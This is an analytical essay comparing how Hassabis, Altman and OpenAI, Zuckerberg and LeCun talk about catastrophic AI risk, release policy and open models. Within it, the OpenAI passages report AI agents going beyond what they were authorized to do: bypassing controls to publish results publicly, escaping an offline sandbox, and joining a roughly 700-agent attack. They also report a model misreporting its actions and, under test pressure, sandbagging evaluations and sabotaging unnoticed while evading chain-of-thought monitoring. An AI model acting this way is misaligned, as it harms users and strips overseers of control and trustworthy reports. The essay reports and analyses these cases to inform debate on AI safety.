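Experts disagree about AGI too. LeCun called the idea of general intelligence based on language models "complete BS" in December 2025, and Hassabis called him "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*. If a dispute with LeCun makes it nonsense to give a probability of disaster, it should also be nonsense to give a date for AGI. Hassabis could answer that he has watched AI improve for many years and can extrapolate, while nobody has watched an AI take control from people. He told Perrigo that his timeline was "like a probability distribution", and he could describe his view of the danger the same way.

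Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Suleyman, also names a year. He considers a "minimal AGI" possible as early as 2028, The Decoder reported. This claim is cautious and isn't about danger, but if 2028 arrives and AI is nowhere near his description, people can trust his forecasts a little less. By contrast, no outcome could show that "non-zero" was the wrong description of the risk, because it is compatible with both a disaster and a safe arrival of AGI. Google DeepMind's chief AI officer used a similar formula in August 2026. She said the odds of AI wiping out humanity were "not zero", but disagreed with Musk's predictions (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*).

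Hassabis has never quantified the danger in these interviews, so outsiders can't tell whether he has become more or less worried while using the same words. His estimate of the time left before AGI fell by more than half between December 2025 and late 2026. Less time to prepare should make a catastrophe more likely, unless safety research has gone better than he expected.

### Uncertainty as a reason to hurry

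Hassabis told Fridman that "cautious optimism" was the only rational approach when uncertainty was high and the stakes were huge. But a signer of the 2023 pause letter could agree on both points and conclude that laboratories should stop until they know more.

He reaches a different conclusion because he also thinks the world needs AI. He told Fridman that he would be really worried for humanity, given climate change, ageing and limited resources, if nothing like AI were on the way. He compared AI to the cavalry when speaking to Perrigo. If he is right, delay would also mean that people die of diseases AI could have helped to cure. But a five-year delay would only postpone most of the benefits, whereas a loss of human control could be permanent. The need for AI is therefore a good reason to press ahead only if slowing down would add little safety, or if getting AI a few years sooner would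 make an enormous difference to the other problems.

Hassabis seems to think that slowing down would meaningfully improve safety. In Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, he said that component shortages and a decline in open research were slowing AI, which "may be a good thing". His optimism is mostly about what people could achieve with enough time.

Uncertainty can also be a reason to act quickly. A doctor who can't tell whether a lump is malignant orders a biopsy that week. Hassabis often reasons this way. In 2023 he warned against delay, and in July 2026 he wrote that "urgent action is needed". His scientific approach does not mean waiting for better evidence, though people who want to wait can easily quote him.

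Hassabis told Fridman that efforts to define and address the risks probably needed to be ten times as large, but his own forecast leaves little time for that work. In early 2024 he hoped to have a better answer about the size of the danger within five years, and said he didn't want to wait until "the eve of AGI". He now expects AGI in late 2028 or 2029, which is about when those five years end.

### What the calm wording leaves readers to work out

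Readers can easily miss how alarming the July 2026 essay is. Hassabis writes that he is confident people can deal with the technical risks, but only if they give themselves "the time and space" to get the next step right. He then says that the field and society are not doing so.

He mentions the slowdown in one clause of a long sentence about how the standards body could adapt. He was still running one of the laboratories that would have to slow down when he wrote it. He also says that people will need robust safeguards to keep control of self-improving systems, but he does not say what would happen if the safeguards failed. He does not use the words "extinction" or "catastrophe", though he had signed a statement about extinction three years earlier. He was more specific in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He said that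 within 18 months, open-source models that no government could control could have dangerous cyber capabilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats.

Hassabis describes the benefits more vividly than the risks. In the essay, he compares AGI with the discovery of fire, calls it miraculous to have made sand think, and looks forward to a golden age of scientific discovery. He adds conditions to these hopes, but a speaker who strictly followed the scientific rule would describe the good and bad outcomes in equal detail.

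Perrigo met the same imbalance when he asked Hassabis for a worst-case scenario. Hassabis named two kinds of risk, misuse by bad actors and loss of control over autonomous systems. Perrigo replied that this wasn't a scenario and asked again. Hassabis then said that people could use the systems to find toxins instead of cures, and moved on to international standards. He had good reason to say that he didn't know how likely the worst case was, but he could have described it without knowing that.

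Part of the explanation may be a rule Hassabis described to Mint. He considers it irresponsible to raise problems without trying to solve them, and says that someone without a solution probably needs to work harder. This helps explain why the July essay devotes so much space to the standards body. Applied strictly, the rule would keep executives quietest about the dangers they understand least, but Hassabis doesn't apply it that strictly. He told Fridman that he had not heard a clear solution for keeping powerful AI from bad actors while giving good actors access.

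Impersonal language also makes it harder to see who is responsible. In June 2026 Hassabis worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). In July he wrote about "competitive dynamics", a phrase that makes decisions by a few companies sound like something that happened to them. His own laboratory had helped drive that competition. Axios reported in December 2025 that advances in Google's Gemini models had led OpenAI to declare a "code red" and forced other companies to rethink their positions. His warning may still be sincere, since one company can't end the race by dropping out.

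### Whether restraint earns credibility

The main case for speaking this way is that governments and scientists stop listening to people who overclaim. Someone who wrongly predicts disaster will have less influence when there is better evidence of danger. Hassabis has influence. He spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories before he published his plan. Axios wrote that he commanded "rare respect across AI's warring camps", and The Decoder described his proposal as specific about countermeasures "without being alarmist".

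It is hard to say how much of this he owes to his tone. Officials would probably listen to a Nobel laureate who had built one of the world's leading AI laboratories even if he spoke much more bluntly. The administration also had a more immediate reason to listen. It had favoured light regulation until a scare over Anthropic's Mythos model, and Hassabis thought the improvised restrictions that followed showed that it needed a sturdier system. By then officials were also hearing much the same request from Amodei, who had publicly put the chance of disaster at 25% and wanted an agency with the power to block unsafe models.

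Moderate wording does not always leave a moderate impression. Speaking in Dublin in October 2026, Hassabis called the summer's hacks "early warning shots" and suggested learning from biology and the nuclear industry how to secure dangerous systems. Two articles reported the talk fairly but with different emphases. Cybernews' *Google's AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* described him as optimistic overall, despite its headline, while The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026) focused on the worse incidents that might follow.

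Some people find even Hassabis's careful statements excessive. A blog post from the law firm Foley & Lardner called his 2023 comparison with climate change "hyperbole", suggested he might want a raise, and told readers to enjoy the poems and funny memes. Someone who thinks AI is mainly good for poems will find any serious warning exaggerated, however carefully a scientist words it.

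## Altman and OpenAI: let people learn about AI by using it

Sam Altman prefers to let people learn about AI by using it, while Hassabis relies on careful wording. OpenAI calls Altman's approach iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems so that the company and the public can learn from each one. Altman first made the full case for it in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT launched.

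Iterative deployment is a safety method and a way to run a business, and it also reflects a view about communication. Altman argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening and to "personally experience the benefits and downsides" of AI. If experience informs people better than warnings do, an executive can improve public understanding more by releasing a product than by giving a speech about danger.

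### How the argument runs

In outline, the process has five steps:

1. The company releases a system that is limited enough for its mistakes to be tolerable.
2. People use it for their own purposes and find out what it can and can't do.
3. The company collects the failures and misuses, including ones it had not thought of.
4. The company improves its safeguards, while schools, employers and governments adapt their habits and rules.
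5. The company releases a more capable system, and the process starts again.

The argument assumes that forecasts about AI are unreliable. Altman wrote in 2023 that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made "planning in a vacuum" very difficult. If he is right, a warning given years ahead will probably be wrong about something important, whereas users at least learn about a system that exists.

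Widespread use also reveals faults that testers miss. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in a million conversations. A company that tests it with 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the problem. If 100 million people then have one conversation each, it will happen about 100 times, and somebody will probably report it. But finding faults this way only makes sense when each occurrence does limited damage. Nobody would choose to discover a fault that could kill millions of people this way. Altman made a similar calculation in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) when he warned that a small misalignment could do a great deal of harm across hundreds of millions of users.

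The people harmed when a company learns this way may not have agreed to take part, either. When OpenAI launched its video app Sora 2 in autumn 2025, users began making videos with other people's characters. Within days, Altman (2025) promised rightsholders more control. He wrote that the company had discussed the issue at length before the launch, but that with a product out "we can do more than just theorize". OpenAI learned quickly, but from complaints by people whose characters were already in the videos.

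### Time to adapt, and no sudden jump

Altman argues for gradual release both because society needs time to adapt and because small steps avoid a sudden jump in capability. The second argument can be right even if the first is wrong.

If AI capability grows at a steady rate, releasing models more often makes each jump smaller but doesn't change how much people have to adapt to in a year. With invented numbers, growth of 12 points a year means one jump of 12 points if a company releases annually, or four jumps of 3 points if it releases quarterly. But if the quarterly releases attract so much money and competition that growth rises to 20 points a year, each jump is still only 5 points, while the total rise after three years is 60 points instead of 36.

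In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman said that one reason for launching products "early and often" was to give society and the technology time to co-evolve. This argument holds only if AI advances slowly enough for people to adapt, they draw the right lessons from today's system, and those lessons apply to the next one. Yet in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he observed that a decade is not long by the standards of how societies usually change. OpenAI's models improve considerably within months.

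The argument about jumps holds only if capability grows smoothly and companies don't get far ahead of the public with unreleased models. OpenAI says it changed its mind about the first condition. According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, the company used to expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, developers could only practise for the moment by treating current systems with far more caution than their abilities seemed to justify. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers can learn most about the next system from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

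Smooth growth can still be very fast. In *The Gentle Singularity* Altman described progress as "one smooth curve", but he also wrote that AI was already helping to build better AI, and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He said that if researchers could do a decade's work in a year, or a month, progress would obviously be much faster. In 2023 he had written that even a transition that started slowly would probably be quick in its final stages. The public would then have the least time to adapt to the strongest systems. He also wrote in 2023 that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, but iterative deployment doesn't provide that coordination.

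Altman is confident that people can adapt to almost anything. He points out how quickly they go from amazement that AI can write a good paragraph to wondering when it will write a good novel. This is true, but getting used to AI is different from understanding its dangers. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years without trouble may reasonably conclude that AI is safe, even if the serious risks come from systems that work quite differently. Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing the essay, but objected that it tried to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default was clearly "for everything to be not fine" (*The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*).

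In the essay, Altman also suggested that the best path might be to solve alignment first, so that AI systems robustly pursue what people really want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. This is in tension with *Reflections*, where he had written five months earlier that the best way to make an AI system safe was to release it gradually into the world. The two are compatible if developers learn about alignment from today's systems and solve it before they distribute superintelligence. But at some point they would then have to stop relying on release to find problems, and Altman did not say how they would recognize that point.

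### Who has to prove what

In 2023 Altman wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its approach to continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. His examples of harms were empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race, but he set no threshold for any of them. He also called for independent audits before release and public standards for when to stop a training run.

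Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, compared this to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change "starts to be a real threat" (*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*). The analogy is a little unfair, because OpenAI was already doing safety research and limiting what its models would do, but Alexander identifies a real weakness. A company that promises to be cautious later also decides when to start, and it may be making a lot of money by then.

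In a related objection, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the 2025 account subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He also disputed OpenAI's claim that its caution over GPT-2 in 2019 came from the old belief in a sudden breakthrough. He said the model's staged release already followed the iterative approach, according to The Decoder.

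His first objection is the more important. Every release policy needs a default for when the evidence is unclear. If OpenAI releases by default, it learns more from use but discovers some dangers only after the public has been exposed to them. Holding back would avoid some of those dangers, but OpenAI would lose the lessons. According to the 2025 account, OpenAI might make exceptions for riskier models by limiting access to trusted users, or by releasing only things the AI had developed and keeping the AI itself inside the company.

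### What people learned from ChatGPT

The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the best example of learning by use. In *Reflections*, Altman recalled that developers had enjoyed talking to an earlier model through a test page, and that OpenAI thought a demo "would show people something important about the future" and help make its models better and safer. At launch, he called ChatGPT "an early demo" with many limitations and "very much a research release", in posts that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison later collected. Willison also cited a Forbes report that OpenAI nearly didn't release it.

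By using ChatGPT, people quickly learned a great deal about what language models could do, more than any essay could have taught so many of them. Hypergrid Business reported that it had a million users within five days, and cited an estimate by UBS analysts of 100 million by January. Students discovered that it could do their homework, just as take-home exams were due. Office workers used it to save time, and some people used it to write phishing emails and computer viruses.

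The launch of ChatGPT also probably made warnings easier to take seriously. The pause letter appeared four months after the launch and the extinction statement two months after that, when much of their audience had tried the technology themselves. Without ChatGPT, both texts would have needed much more explanation, though nobody can say how they would have been received.

The first ChatGPT answered questions in text, so there was a lot about AI that people could not learn by using it. They could not see what an AI agent does when it works on a problem for days, runs into a security barrier and has the skill to get past it. They also could not see what more capable models were doing inside the laboratory, or how a later model would behave when it had learned to recognize a test. A teacher who used ChatGPT in December 2022 had good evidence that homework needed rethinking, but learned almost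 nothing about whether humans could lose control of AI.

The launch also shows that gradual technical progress can feel sudden to the public. ChatGPT was a fairly small technical step, since developers already had access to similar models, but it shocked the public. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always expected a tipping point, but that "to our surprise, it turned out to be this". OpenAI planned the demo without foreseeing its effect, so it was hardly controlling how much people learned about AI at once.

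Rivals responded quickly to ChatGPT. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and Anthropic released Claude in March. Altman has written that the launch started a growth curve unlike anything seen before in the company or the industry. Two months before the launch, he had emailed OpenAI's board about an approach to releases that he thought would discourage competitors from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for newcomers to raise money. The email, which Willison quoted, became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman. ChatGPT had the opposite effect. It also accelerated a race, one of three harms that Altman would soon give as reasons to change course, although people can disagree about whether the race was already unsafe.

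OpenAI later called the launch a "Rorschach test", after the inkblots that psychologists ask patients to interpret. It said that people who expected AI to advance in a sudden leap thought the launch was bad for safety, while people who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn. This account leaves out that someone could expect steady progress and value the lessons, but still think the launch did more harm than good because it made everyone develop AI faster.

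### Failures before release

In 2026, OpenAI encountered its most serious failures, including the Hugging Face attack, before releasing the main models involved to the public. The day before it first disclosed that attack, the company published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about a different model that it had built to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

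A few OpenAI employees were using this model under monitoring. Earlier models tended to stop when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. Once, when told to post its results only to an internal channel, it got around the controls and published them on a public website. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught such behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, because each action can seem harmless by itself. When OpenAI replayed some of the original tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

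OpenAI said the episode had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It did support the approach as a safety method, since the company gave the model to a small group, found problems that no test had predicted, and fixed many of them before wider use. But the public didn't learn about AI in the way Altman had described in 2023. Employees experienced the problems directly, while everyone else read about them in a blog post, the kind of written account that direct experience was supposed to improve on.

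OpenAI's unreleased model also influenced work outside the company. Other participants in the same programming contest had seen the model's technique before OpenAI closed the public post, and several later record attempts built on that technique. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which credited the OpenAI post. This did no harm, but it shows that outsiders can encounter an unreleased system before anyone has told them how it behaves.

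In another failure in September, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

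The public's experience of AI may also have become less representative. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran retrospective tests after the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. Customers were therefore using a much better-behaved setup than the one in which the attack took place, and could not have foreseen the attack from their own experience.

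### GPT-6 Astra and its shelved successor

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of OpenAI limiting a release because of a dangerous capability. On 7 August 2026 the company told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model and had paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had confirmed the critical rating, which no model had received before. Under OpenAI's risk framework, a model with this rating can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access.

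The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, paused some frontier training for two weeks, and held back some larger runs until 28 August. Altman presented the pause as keeping an old promise, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This partly answers Alexander's ExxonMobil comparison, since OpenAI did slow down, somewhat to its own disadvantage. But the training pause came after an attack on another company, which is rather late for a policy meant to keep the stakes low while people learn.

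OpenAI began releasing Astra in stages on 3 September. A limited set of organizations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the strongest cyber functions, and defenders were to get wider access later. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted early access so that businesses could fix their vulnerabilities.

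This argument about adaptation is in some ways better than the one from 2023, because it is specific about who has to adapt, what they should do, and why they need to do it before everyone else gets access. A head start like this works best when the problem is a list of flaws to repair. It does much less for schools, labour markets or legislatures, which cannot adapt in a few days. The arrangement is also convenient for OpenAI, which considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). That doesn't make the restriction a pretext, because a company can protect the public and make money from security products at the same time.

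OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it in late September because it fell short of the company's standards. The model was better at seeing difficult tasks through, but more likely to go beyond what the user had authorized, and in some tests it misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and communicating with users. She described a trade-off in which the persistence that helps an agent get past obstacles can also take it past its limits. OpenAI plans to find the cause and use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

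The decision supports testing before release but weakens one premise of iterative deployment. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Within four weeks it rejected the next version because the model's behaviour had got worse in important respects. Capability can therefore grow smoothly from one model to the next while behaviour does not, so good experience with one model is weak evidence about its successor. OpenAI had said in 2025 that insights from earlier models were useful but "not definitive" for later ones.

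### Disclosure in place of experience

OpenAI's documents from 2026 suggest a sequence for release and disclosure, though the company has not set it out in one place. Employees use a new model under monitoring. If the company finds serious problems, it pauses and describes some of them publicly. It gives the riskiest functions to selected outsiders first. It publishes test results alongside the public version, which it watches for misbehaviour. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI promised to share what it learned and to be clear about what remained uncertain.

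Some of these disclosures contain information that people could never get by using the product. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. When testers pushed Astra to evade this monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that testers had instructed it to do these things, and that Astra otherwise respected restrictions better than Sol. Even so, the finding is a problem for iterative deployment, because the third step of that process is to collect failures, and a model that can hide a failure can interrupt the process there.

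Readers of these accounts also have to trust OpenAI's choice of what to include. OpenAI's tests found Astra better aligned than Sol, but Mint reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found it more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations. The two results come from different tests and may both be right, but someone who read only OpenAI's overview would have had a more reassuring picture. Some disclosures also came late. Engadget's account of the shelving lists break-ins and attempted break-ins that came to light only after the Hugging Face attack did, as well as more than 50 cases in which OpenAI's agents had posted users' images to photo-sharing sites.

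On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed rules for the next stage. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which could loosen as safety techniques improve, and they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. At least at those thresholds, this would reverse the default that Brundage had criticized, because developers would have to show that it was safe to continue.

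To help set those thresholds, OpenAI said it would publish its models' perplexity over time, though it considers the figures commercially sensitive. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest approximation to a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations.

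Such a figure would help rival laboratories and regulators see how fast OpenAI was advancing, including with models it had not released, provided everyone measured it on the same text in the same way. Most people could do very little with it, and it doesn't show whether a model follows instructions or tells the truth about its work. Altman nevertheless wants the public to settle the larger question. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he wrote that "soon society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI may become. If OpenAI keeps its riskiest models inside the company, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, people will have to make that decision about systems they have never used.

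## Zuckerberg and LeCun: why they reject catastrophic warnings

OpenAI now keeps a model inside the company when it doubts that the model is safe to release. In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that some labs were training more advanced models without releasing them and called this "quite dangerous", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

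Zuckerberg and his former colleague Yann LeCun both reject warnings of catastrophe, but for different reasons. Zuckerberg objects mainly to the effects of the warnings, which he says delay the benefits of AI and encourage governments to leave it in a few hands. LeCun's case is mainly about the technology. He argues that today's language models won't reach human-level intelligence and that intelligent machines won't want to dominate anyone. They also contradict each other, since Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years".

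### Zuckerberg's case from consequences

During a Facebook Live session on 23 July 2017, a viewer asked Zuckerberg about Musk's fear of AI, The Next Web (2017) reported. He replied that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were negative and, in some ways, "pretty irresponsible". One of his reasons, according to the World Economic Forum (2017), was that AI would save lives by making cars safer. Musk responded two days later that Zuckerberg's understanding of AI was "limited". Zuckerberg then mentioned an award-winning Facebook paper on AI, Fortune (2017) reported, but neither reply addressed the other man's argument.

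The argument about cars shows that warnings can do harm, but not that the harm outweighs the benefit. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that safer cars would save 100,000 lives a year and that warnings delay them by two years. The delay would then lead to 200,000 deaths. With eight billion people alive, the warnings would still be worth it if they lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 40,000. The charge of irresponsibility therefore depends heavily on a further belief, either that the danger is tiny or that warnings do nothing to reduce it.

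By August 2026 Zuckerberg had a much fuller argument. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he published shortly after Meta reported its own test break-in, he explicitly discusses existential risk and says humanity must keep control of superintelligence. He still finds it surprising that AI developers' discourse is "so filled with doom", and he doesn't understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. That is a fair question about his rivals' consistency, but it doesn't show that their warnings are wrong, because people can be right about the danger of something they are building.

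The essay was part of a wider effort to change the tone of the debate. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) described a July advertisement in which Meta invited viewers to "call us optimists, call us dreamers". Zuckerberg also told The New York Times that the debate needed voices "bringing realism", according to The News International's *Zuckerberg's AI media blitz*.

He now gives a catastrophic warning of his own, though. He writes that the most dangerous scenario for human control of AI is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. This might produce a single superintelligence that no other system could check. He therefore disagrees with Amodei and Altman less about whether AI could end badly than about which precautions would make that more likely.

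### Meta's changing line on open models

Publishing AI models is the obvious way to prevent a few companies from controlling AI. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. In 2024 Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", because it would spread the benefits and keep power from concentrating. But he has also said on a podcast, according to Fortune (2025), that a significant change in capabilities might make open release unsafe.

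A year later he seemed closer to using that exception. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, he wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He warned of "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The letter makes it hard to argue that he simply dismisses risk. Being careful about open-sourcing also suited Meta's business, since a company can more easily charge for a model that customers cannot download.

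In August 2026 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would resume releasing some open models. Meta made the weights of Muse Glimmer public and promised to do the same for a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). A few weeks later Zuckerberg told an interviewer that "it's not that everything we do is open source either".

Zuckerberg's selective release policy is reasonable, but it weakens his larger argument. When people use a model on Meta's computers, Meta keeps most of the control and can change or withdraw it. Downloading the weights gives people a good deal of control, but then nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. A more powerful model strengthens both his argument about power, which favours releasing it, and his safety concerns, which favour withholding it.

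He offers two partial remedies. One is a private mode in which even Meta can't see what a person tells their AI agent. The other lets Meta's independent directors approve safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He also notes that Meta is a founder-controlled company, and a controlling shareholder can usually replace directors who oppose them.

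### Whether superintelligence for everyone would be safer

Zuckerberg's main argument for wide access is a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the better case would win more often. Similarly, he argues that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would find and fix the flaws first.

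The lawyers are a good example because a judge applies the same rules to both sides. Hacking is a harder case, though defenders have an advantage because they can repair a flaw once for everybody. Zuckerberg points out that Hugging Face relied on open models to patch its systems after the July attack. This supports his claim that defenders benefit from open models, but the attackers were also AI models, and the defenders were repairing damage already done.

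The argument is weakest for biology. Suppose a billion people have a capable model and each has a one in ten billion chance per year of starting a pandemic with it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 10% a year. If only a thousand vetted scientists had access, with the same individual odds, it would be one in ten million. Wide access would also help people develop vaccines, but a single escaped pathogen could make it necessary to vaccinate billions of people.

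Zuckerberg concedes that history provides little evidence about this risk. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a significant scale, and that if harmful examples begin to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". Waiting for examples is sensible for fraud or spam, but the first engineered pandemic could be the catastrophe. His proposals to control dangerous physical materials and approve new treatments faster are better because they would help even if he has misjudged the odds.

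To prevent loss of control, Zuckerberg wants many AI agents with different goals to compete and check one another. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against this approach, because about 700 agents cooperated in it and none of the others stopped them. But they were all OpenAI's agents, and Zuckerberg wants several laboratories to build models with different values. Nobody yet knows whether such models would restrain each other or work together when that served their goals.

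The theory is weakest on AI that improves itself. Zuckerberg says people will stay in charge if they direct the significant majority of the world's AI computing power towards their own goals. But he also says a self-improving system might get 100 or more times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power. If that system runs on a share *f* of the computing power and is *m* times as efficient as the rest, its share of the total intelligence is *fm* / (*fm* + 1 − *f*). With *f* at 20% and *m* at 100, that is about 96%. To keep it below half at that efficiency, people would have to give the system less than 1% of the computing power. They could avoid this by applying each improvement to everyone's agents at once, but then they would depend on the self-improving system to report its improvements.

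Zuckerberg also writes that once billions of people use and scrutinize personal agents, developers "will have solved alignment", at least to individuals' interests. Mass adoption would show that agents behave well enough in ordinary use for people to trust them, but not how they would behave with much more power or in situations that users never see.

Fortune (2026) quoted a hostile response to the essay from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the 2023 pause letter. He called Meta's path "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment" and wanted governments to help pause advanced AI. Like Zuckerberg, he says he wants individuals to flourish, but he thinks they need controllable tools for that, not superintelligence.

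### Each laboratory at its own pace

When Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg replied that each laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace on its own. He told NBC News that the industry did not need to coordinate, according to *Usai Tolak Perlambatan AI, Zuckerberg Salip Michael Dell sebagai Orang Terkaya Keempat* (2026), an Indonesian report. He argued that customers would abandon agents that ignored their wishes and that companies would be liable for the harm their systems caused.

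Zuckerberg's example was Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. He said Meta had delayed it "for several months to focus on safety and security", without asking its competitors to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). The delay concerned a consumer product that can read a person's email and book flights, though news reports often called Muse a model. In another interview, he said Meta already had a good version months earlier and wanted to get the privacy and security right (Asianet Newsable, *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*). Muse went to the top of the app charts after its launch on 8 September, so the delay doesn't seem to have hurt Meta much.

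The example shows that commercial incentives can work when the customer is the person at risk. Someone whose agent leaks their messages will stop using it. But a customer has no such reason to leave if the same agent helps a stranger design a pathogen. Liability helps less as the harm gets larger, because a company worth $2 trillion can pay for at most 4% of a $50 trillion disaster. The company therefore has too little financial reason to prevent one, even if the courts work perfectly.

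Zuckerberg's own essay contains the best argument for coordination. He writes that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable", that delaying American models by a month could add significant risk, and that a laboratory which doesn't put substantial computing power into self-improving AI will fall behind. If all this is true, a laboratory that slows down alone puts itself at a serious disadvantage. He even writes that if self-improving systems show signs of harmful behaviour, "we should coordinate". In September he suggested instead that laboratories could commit most of their computing power to products for people, as Meta had done. That would be a kind of agreement on pace, though nobody would enforce it.

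Events since then support both sides. OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without any industry agreement, which is what Zuckerberg said a responsible laboratory could do. But the pauses began only after the Hugging Face attack, and his argument depends on laboratories slowing down before serious harm occurs.

His refusal also matters more now than it did in September. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, reported that Zuckerberg repeated it in October, the week Meta released two models that he said had reached the frontier. She compared a slowdown to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, since the other companies would have to speed up again or let Meta pass them. A company well behind the leaders could have stayed out of an agreement without weakening it much.

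### LeCun's case from technology

LeCun would think much of this discussion premature. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were preposterous, and in October 2024 he dismissed them just as bluntly to The Wall Street Journal. Leaving Meta hasn't softened his view. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026), a French account of his position, says he puts the probability of an existential catastrophe close to zero. The argument goes roughly like this:

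1. Language models produce fluent text but have no real understanding of the physical world and no common sense, so making them larger won't produce human-level intelligence.
2. Machines will pass through something like the intelligence of a rat and then a dog before they reach ours, which will give people time to notice problems.
3. Intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Humans have that wish because of how they evolved, and machines did not evolve that way.
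4. Engineers will build advanced AI to pursue specific objectives within structural guardrails.
5. They will make it safe as they develop it, as they did with jet engines.

Any of these steps could be wrong without making the others wrong. If language models did reach human-level intelligence next year, machines might still have no wish to dominate. The first step is also only about timing, so it can show at most that the danger is further off.

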